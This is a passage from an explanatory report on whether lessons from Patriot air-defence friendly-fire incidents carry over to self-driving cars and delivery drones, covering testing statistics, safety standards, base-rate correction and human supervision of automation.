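The formula requires independent trials, but samples from one drive are far from independent because neighbouring samples show mostly the same objects. The nuScenes validation set has 6,019 samples from 150 drives, taken half a second apart. If a detector made no serious error in any sample, counting each sample as a trial would put its error rate below 0.05%. If each drive counts as one trial, the limit is 2%.

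Unknown objects break another assumption, that the test contains the same mix of objects as future driving. Developers can test only objects that somebody has thought of or already met. If a car passes 30,000 independent trials with ladders, mattresses and tyres, developers can put an upper limit on its failure rate for those objects, but not for a crane boom, even if they run more trials with ladders.

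Statisticians can estimate how often new kinds of object will appear with the Good–Turing method, which divides the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of objects seen. Suppose a fleet has logged 100,000 unusual objects, and 400 types appear only once in the log. The chance that the next unusual object will be of a new type is then about 0.4%. A developer who cautiously assumes that the car fails on every new type can't claim a failure rate below 0.4% for unusual objects. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000 from a log of the same size, the developer would need fewer than ten types that appear only once.

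This estimate works only while the roads stay much the same. It also depends on how finely people divide objects into types. If they count every colour of mattress as a separate type, new types will seem more common.

### What the standards ask for

Sensor loss and unknown objects fall under different international standards for road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic equipment, and ISO 21448 covers hazards from equipment that works as designed but isn't good enough. Possenti and colleagues place hardware, calibration and software faults under ISO 26262 and environmental problems such as fog under ISO 21448. Unknown objects also fall under ISO 21448, because no equipment has malfunctioned. A misaligned camera in fog involves both standards, so a company that gives each standard to a separate team could fail to test the combination.

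The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 requires developers to address known hazardous situations, search for unknown ones, and justify the risk that remains. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence, but lets developers set most of the pass criteria. This flexibility suits a field where test methods change quickly, but it also lets two companies claim to follow the same standard after very different tests.

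UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for automated lane keeping, is more specific about sensor loss. The system must check itself for failures, ask the driver to take over, and stop the car if the driver doesn't respond. UN negotiators have since worked on a broader regulation for automated driving that also relies on a safety case. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and NHTSA often acts only after a problem appears on the road, as with Waymo's recalls.

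The 2023 US directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic tests, including against opponents who adapt, but sets no maximum error rate. ISO 21448, UL 4600 and Regulation No. 157 set no minimum share of unknown objects that a system must detect. Such a minimum would mean little without an agreed set of test objects, and developers could then train their software on that set.

### What Patriot's tests had already shown

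According to Hawley, operational tests of Patriot before the 2003 war revealed misclassifications that software upgrades did not fully fix. Developers kept looking for technical solutions, such as more artificial intelligence and better non-cooperative recognition, while the test findings were not incorporated into tactics, operating procedures or crew training.

The Army assumed that crews would catch the software's mistakes but never tested whether they did. Testers could have measured this directly by showing trained crews tracks that the software had mislabelled and counting how many of the errors they caught. Instead, they relied heavily on questionnaires and interviews, and the Army treated soldiers' performance as a support matter, separate from the system's performance. When tests did reveal problems with crews, officials often dismissed them as training issues to fix later, and most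 were never fixed.

After the war, the Army tested upgraded software that it had written partly to prevent more friendly fire. Hawley's team, which evaluated the crews during the test, found that simulated friendly-fire incidents were still "all-too-frequent", as were the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks and lost network connections. The crews had attended their training but had not reached the required standard, and the testers rewrote parts of the test to work around their weaknesses. This made it hard to tell how many errors came from the software and how many from inexperience. The request to release the software still mostly left out the crews' problems.

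Hawley's field is crews, so he has an interest in arguing that they need more attention. But he also criticises his own profession for working on Patriot for 20 years without raising the alarm. His most useful explanation is that programme managers had to produce a repair plan for faulty equipment before its release, whereas the Army's independent evaluator could only report faulty training to the commands responsible, which didn't have to reply.

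## Do military findings hold for civilian vehicles?

Some military findings also hold for civilian vehicles. For example, people supervise automation poorly in cars and airliners as well as in missile batteries. Military error rates, however, are almost useless for estimating how often a car or a delivery drone will make a mistake. Other findings describe how things go wrong in both settings but can't be used to predict how often.

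Hawley (2017) goes further in *Patriot Wars*, writing that lessons from older automated systems apply directly to newer ones such as self-driving cars. He suspects that the newer systems' promoters assume "that old stuff doesn't apply". He has worked on air defence for more than 35 years, but the paper also describes a case in which the Army carried an idea from one system to another and got it badly wrong.

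### From Safeguard to Patriot

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each shot, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space.

That logic suited Safeguard because it had few other objects to confuse with a warhead, and because the military would have accepted a high risk of mistakes in a nuclear war. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among aircraft of every kind. When the Army first fielded it, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, ballistic missiles arrived too fast for crews to handle by hand, so the Army came to rely on the automatic mode afterwards. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's protocols, displays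 and software were poorly suited to the conditions of the 2003 Iraq War.

Patriot differed from Safeguard in the share of objects that were harmless and in the consequences of hitting one, although the logic looked reusable because both systems used radar to find missiles and interceptors to destroy them. A robotaxi differs from a Patriot battery far more than Patriot did from Safeguard.

### What has to match

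A finding from one setting should hold in another if, in both, each kind of object produces the same sensor readings and is equally common, and misidentifying it has the same consequences. It also matters whether the machine has a safe default action, whether anyone is trying to deceive it, how long it has to decide, and what its human supervisors are supposed to do.

| Condition | Air defence | Self-driving cars | Delivery drones |
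|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance of each class | Radar tracks that change with routes, aircraft types and tactics | Close-range images that change with weather, place and clothing | Distant specks that change with cloud, light and background |
| Base rates | Friends can outnumber enemies by thousands to one | People and vehicles are common, strange objects rare and varied | Crewed aircraft are rare, and the silent share varies by place |
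| Cost of each error | Wrong shot kills friends or civilians; missed missile kills the people defended | Needless stop usually costs little; missed pedestrian may die | Needless manoeuvre costs time; missed aircraft may crash |
| Safe default | None that is safe in both cases | Slow down or stop, though not always on a motorway | Descend, turn, hover or land, if the way is clear |
| Adversary | Hides, imitates and jams | Rare | Rare, though some pilots choose not to broadcast |
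| Time to decide | Seconds to about a minute | Often a second or two | About 20 seconds in the earlier example |
| Human's role | Crew supervises and can stop or authorise a shot | Driver supervises, or remote staff answer questions | Operator may have to approve a manoeuvre |

Few findings depend on all seven. For example, a radar classifier's accuracy depends mainly on how objects look, while an operator's alertness depends on the job and on how rarely anything happens.

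For engineers, the most useful difference is that an unsure car usually has a safe default, which is to slow down. An air-defence battery has no equivalent, because holding fire protects a friendly aircraft but not the people under a real missile. Defaults don't transfer easily even between vehicles. Military drones that lose contact may fly to a safe area or land by themselves, according to Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026), whereas a power cut in San Francisco suggested that robotaxis were poorly prepared for emergencies. Car companies can also plan for lost contact, but they need a different response, because a stopped car may block an ambulance while a drone can circle over empty ground without getting in anyone's way.

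### Correcting for a new base rate

A change in base rates is the only one of these differences with an exact correction. If a classifier learned with one mix of objects and then meets another, its probabilities need adjusting:

new probability of a class ∝ old probability × new base rate ÷ old base rate

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The engineer calculates the right-hand side for each class, then scales the results to add up to 100%.

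Suppose a classifier learned from equal numbers of hostile and friendly aircraft, and it gives a track a 90% probability of being hostile. The Defense Science Board rounded the mix in the 2003 war to 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. The two classes then come to:

hostile: 0.9 × (1 ÷ 4,001) ÷ 0.5 = 0.00045

friendly: 0.1 × (4,000 ÷ 4,001) ÷ 0.5 = 0.19995

The hostile term is 0.00045 out of a total of 0.2004, so the corrected probability that the track is hostile is about 0.2%, although the track looks the same as before. The original classifier would have to report a hostile probability above 99.975% for an enemy to be more likely than a friend.

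Classifiers often report probabilities that are too high, and *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that engineers need to calibrate them before making this correction. If the right probability for a track is 99% with equal numbers of each class, but the classifier reports 99.98%, the correction gives 56% instead of 2.4%. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains that changing the base rate can change the size of an error in the probability, but not of an error in the logarithm of the odds. Here the classifier overstates the odds about fiftyfold both before and after the correction.

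The same formula can lead a car to act at a lower corrected probability than the one at which the battery held fire, because failing to detect a person does far more harm than stopping needlessly. Suppose a detector was trained on equal numbers of people and harmless shapes, but only one shape in 1,000 on a motorway is a person. A score of 50% then falls to 0.1% after correction, which is about the threshold at which the car in the earlier example should begin to brake.

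Someone also has to supply the new base rate, and nine missiles in 30 days is a small sample. If the launches were independent, the true 30-day average could plausibly have been from about 4 to 17. With 41,000 flights, that range gives roughly 2,400 to 10,000 friends per missile, and the probability that the 90% track is a missile ends up between 0.1% and 0.4%. The uncertainty wouldn't change the decision here, but it could in a war where the enemy starts flying many more aircraft overnight.

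### When the correction fails

The formula works only if each class looks the same as it did in training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the example of a disease outbreak. A doctor should suspect the disease more readily because more patients have it, but it still causes the same symptoms. *Shift Happens* (2021) distinguishes this from cases in which the appearance of a class also changes. In those cases, knowing the new proportions is not enough.

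Objects often change appearance in war, partly because enemies want them to, but the change can also be accidental. The Tornado was still a friendly jet when it descended towards its base, but the descent made it resemble a missile. On the road, a pedestrian may look different in a thick coat or when pushing a bicycle. A sensor dropout changes the appearance of every class at once, since a person detected by camera and lidar produces different data from a person detected by camera alone.

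The correction formula doesn't work for unknown objects because it divides by a class's base rate in training, which for them is zero. It can shift probability between classes the system was trained on, such as friend and enemy or car and cyclist, but it can't create a class for an object missing from training, such as a shopping trolley.

### People supervise automation poorly

Evidence from both fields suggests that military findings on human supervision apply to civilian vehicles. Hawley concludes that people are very poor at supervisory control, in which a machine does the work and a person watches for mistakes. The general who commissioned his investigation described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In January 2017 Hawley predicted that drivers would have the same trouble taking over from a self-driving car quickly and smoothly. Fourteen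 months later, the operator of the Uber test car in Tempe was watching television on her phone before the car's fatal crash.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares Tesla drivers, airline pilots and the crews of two air-defence systems. US regulators had found at least 13 fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a role. Tesla's president at the time admitted, after testing the system in 2016, that he had missed motorway exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. Trained soldiers and car owners with no special training have little in common, so the most likely shared cause of their errors is the task of watching a machine that is usually right.

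However, drivers and Patriot crews tend to make different mistakes. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of omission, when a person does nothing because the machine gave no warning, from errors of commission, when a person follows the machine's wrong advice. Their Tesla cases are mostly errors of omission, and their Patriot cases are mostly errors of commission. A camera that makes a driver look up from a phone may prevent an error of omission, but it wouldn't help a Patriot crew who are already looking at the screen and believe the label on it. The crew needs evidence that doesn't depend on the same software.

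How much people over-rely on a machine also varies with the organisation. Kahn and colleagues describe the Army's use of Patriot as biased towards the system and the Navy's use of Aegis, its ship-defence system, as biased towards the human. Accidents have happened under the Navy's approach too, including one in which distrust of the automation did harm. Hawley himself names air traffic control and carrier flight decks as places where people stay alert in complex, unpredictable conditions. These organisations select, train and supervise their staff, which a carmaker can't do with its customers. Many of those customers learn about a new driving feature from software update notes.

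Robotaxis have no driver to lose concentration, but they have remote staff. Mary Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who later studied drone operators, thinks robotaxi companies are repeating mistakes the military made with its early drones. In one of her examples, reported by Axios, a Waymo operator told a car to turn left because the traffic light looked yellow in the delayed video feed, when it had already turned red. Delay affects any remote operator in this way. Unlike an early military drone, a car can check a remote instruction against its own cameras, if its designers built it to do so.

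Cummings's comparison of controls is weaker. Drone operators once shut down an engine when they meant to launch a missile, and some companies steer shuttle buses with video-game controllers, which she believes contributed to a crash in Orlando. Confusing controls probably caused errors in both cases, but two incidents don't show that the risk is similar. Her point about workload is better supported, because it matches the general's complaint. Staff who watch many vehicles can be bored for hours, then overwhelmed when a power cut stops dozens of cars at once.

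Hawley's remedy for Patriot, giving well-trained operators more control, applies less well to civilian vehicles than his diagnosis does. Even in air defence, it is unclear how much time operators would have to use that control. The British inquiry found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, while Hawley put the time for the engagement decision at under 10 seconds, though they may have been counting from different moments. A driver who looks up to see a pedestrian 20 metres ahead has less time than either estimate.

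### Identification equipment fails silently

This holds for civilian aircraft and drones, because they use similar equipment. It is only an analogy for cars.

McCarthy (2013) re-examined the Tornado accident in his MIT thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*. He presumed that ground crews would test an aircraft's IFF with the codes they had just loaded. Such a test shows that the set works, but an aircraft with the wrong codes still passes. He recommended checking the codes against an independent source, then querying the aircraft after take-off and each time a new controller took over. The pilots would then learn at once if their set had not replied.

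The same weakness exists in civil aviation, where a pilot may not know that an ADS-B transmitter has failed or is sending the wrong address. McCarthy's in-flight check would work too, if a ground station confirmed to the pilot that it was receiving the broadcast. It wouldn't help with gliders and balloons that have no transmitter.

A car doesn't wait for other road users to identify themselves, so it has no equivalent of a missing reply. The closest parallel is a camera that keeps sending pictures after glare has made them useless. But a washed-out picture contains some evidence of the problem, and the car may be able to compare it with lidar, whereas a pilot with a dead transponder may have no evidence at all. The military fix, a self-test before the journey, would not catch glare, because a camera can pass the test and be blinded by the sun ten minutes later.

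McCarthy's method applies more widely than his findings. It is a way to find unsafe interactions between parts of a system, based on the principle that accidents can happen even when no part has failed. Waymo's school-bus recall fits that principle well, so the method could help investigate cars too. This similarity isn't evidence that cars and missile batteries fail equally often.

### Identity gets attached to the wrong track

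The mechanism behind this error exists in every system that tracks moving objects. The software must classify each sensor detection as an object it is already tracking or a new one. A mistake can give an object another's identity or separate it from its own tracking history.

The Patriot interceptor that hit Lieutenant White's Hornet may have been launched at a missile that didn't exist. In 2007 Hawley wrote that the software had misclassified the Hornet as a ballistic missile, but ten years later, in *Patriot Wars*, Hawley wrote that radar interference had created a false missile track. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had put their launchers on standby to get a second look at each target. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The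 interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker and found the Hornet instead.

If that is right, the track never belonged to the aircraft, so nobody had to confuse the two flight paths. That would explain how a fighter could be "mistaken" for something that flies so differently. This is one expert's account, and the official findings on the accident remain largely secret, though Hawley had access to the inquiries' documents.

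Military and civilian systems have both failed to keep the right information attached to the right object. On the Vincennes, an operator probably attached a military code to an airliner, and Hawley reported that wrongly matched tracks were still common in Patriot's tests after the war. In Tempe, Uber's software discarded Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions when her label changed. This fault was slightly different from the one on the Vincennes because the software lost correct information rather than adding false information, but engineers can test for either fault in any vehicle.

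How often a system splits one object into two tracks, or merges two objects into one, depends on the setting. Air-defence networks combine reports from radars many kilometres apart, so a small timing or alignment error can split one aircraft into two tracks. A car's sensors sit within a few metres of each other, but its software may have to separate pedestrians walking shoulder to shoulder. A delivery drone's camera might detect a glider close to where ADS-B reports a light aircraft. If the software merges the two, the glider will have no track of its own.

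The consequences of false detections also differ. A car that detects a non-existent object brakes, and the vehicle behind may hit it. According to Hawley, Patriot's detection of a non-existent missile led to the death of a pilot who had nothing to do with the error.

### Accuracy falls outside the test conditions

Experiments in both fields support this. Shaya's radar classifier did far worse in new scenes than in familiar ones, and some car detectors lose most of their score when a sensor fails. Hawley reports the same pattern in people. In tests of Patriot's later software, mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred, particularly when events did not go as planned and crews faced situations they had never trained for.

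Evidence from real roads comes from Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*. She sorted crashes of self-driving cars in California in 2023 into four groups:

| Type of crash | Share |
|---|---|
| Possible false detection, with the car struck from behind | 50% |
| Unexpected action by another road user | 33% |
| Missed detection | 10% |
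| Planning mistake | 7% |

According to Cummings, developers had anticipated only the last two types, so 83% of the crashes were of types that emerged after the cars reached public roads. This is a good argument for testing on physical ranges as well as in simulators. The largest group is possible false detections, but the true share of false detections could be well below 50%. Cummings counts a car that braked and was hit from behind as a *possible* false detection, but human-driven cars are also hit from behind in about 30% of their crashes, usually without the driver having braked for an object that wasn't there.

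The size of the performance drop in military systems doesn't predict the drop in civilian vehicles, because the causes differ. Shaya's radar network relies on the ground around a vehicle, whereas BEVFusion depends on lidar. Removing the background from a car's training images wouldn't fix BEVFusion's problem, nor would training with missing sensors fix the radar network's.

Developers also differ in how soon they learn about such problems. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces some military accidents to the way armed forces buy software. If operators can comment only during final testing, it is too late to change the basic design. A robotaxi company can watch its fleet every day and send out an update within weeks, which is a reason to expect fewer such accidents in cars. But fast updates bring a different risk, since one led to Waymo's school-bus violations.

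### Error rates don't travel

The military's error rates can serve as a first estimate for civilian systems, or the other way round, only if the proportions of the classes are all that differs between the two settings. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains that in this case a classifier's true-positive rate (the share of real targets it catches) and false-positive rate (the share of harmless objects it flags) stay good estimates.

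Even if a classifier's true-positive and false-positive rates stay the same, the share of its alarms that are correct can change greatly with the ratio of friends to enemies. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of enemies and 1% of friends. With equal numbers of each, about 99% of its alarms are correct. With 4,000 friends for each enemy, it flags 40 friends for every 0.9 enemies, so only about 2% of its alarms are correct.

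Rates measured in air defence have no counterpart in cars, because the objects, sensors and classes are all different. Patriot's 18% friendly-fire share is the most tempting figure to misuse, but it is a poor guide even to Patriot's own future performance. In Shaya's results, a radar network's accuracy did not hold from one stretch of ground to another, so there is no reason to expect it to predict how a camera performs in Phoenix.

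None of these researchers gave the same software or the same operators both a military and a civilian task and compared the errors, which would measure transfer directly. Kahn and colleagues come closest by comparing cars, airliners and missile systems. But they chose cases in which something had gone wrong, so their comparison shows that over-reliance occurs in each field but not where it is more common.

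### From the road to the battlefield

Armed forces rarely publish their systems' failures, while US companies must report many crashes of automated cars. Cummings therefore argues for applying lessons from cars to weapons. She points out that a weapon can use the same AI as a household device. But she also writes that most AI in today's weapons still follows hand-written rules, though large efforts are under way to add neural networks. Her lessons from cars therefore apply mainly to the weapons that armed forces are now developing, and to drones with onboard recognition like those in Ukraine.

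CSIS's *National Security Implications of Leadership in Autonomous Vehicles* describes only potential military uses of self-driving technology. Neither source names a weapon that uses a particular civilian vision model or driving dataset, so public evidence of such use is thin.

Civilian and military systems need different lists of classes. The nuScenes detection task has ten, including "truck", "construction vehicle" and "pedestrian", but no tank. A closed-set network trained on it might label a tank a construction vehicle because both have tracks. It would label a soldier, a farmer and a prisoner with his hands up all as pedestrians, and no confidence threshold would separate them. Engineers can retrain the network with military classes, but its original training images were taken at street level, while a drone's camera films from above.

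Deception is another problem. Drivers seldom disguise their cars, so driving datasets contain almost no disguised vehicles. If a weapon uses a public model, the enemy can download the same model and test camouflage against it before the battle.

The consequences of an error also depend on how the detector is used. In a weapon, a pedestrian detector with a car's low braking threshold would suit a check that prevents firing when people may be nearby. Using it to choose targets would be disastrous, because at a threshold of 0.1%, up to 999 of every 1,000 objects it selected might not be people. A military buyer therefore can't judge from accuracy alone which of the two uses is safe.

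Cummings sometimes draws too broad a lesson from a crash. She writes that the Cruise car dragged a pedestrian because computer vision has no memory and the car "forgot" the pedestrian was there. Exponent's investigation found that the software had misjudged where on the car the collision happened, which is a narrower cause. A weapons designer who followed Cummings's account would work on memory, whereas Exponent's finding suggests testing what the system does when it is wrong about an object's position.

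Her argument about human help is more convincing. A robotaxi that can't interpret a scene can stop and ask a remote agent, and she stresses that every company's cars still depend on this help. Many weapons move too fast for a person to oversee them meaningfully, so she wants people to certify the AI after physical tests and before use. This argument applies best to missiles and other fast weapons, because a slow surveillance drone with a working radio link can wait for an answer, much as a robotaxi can.
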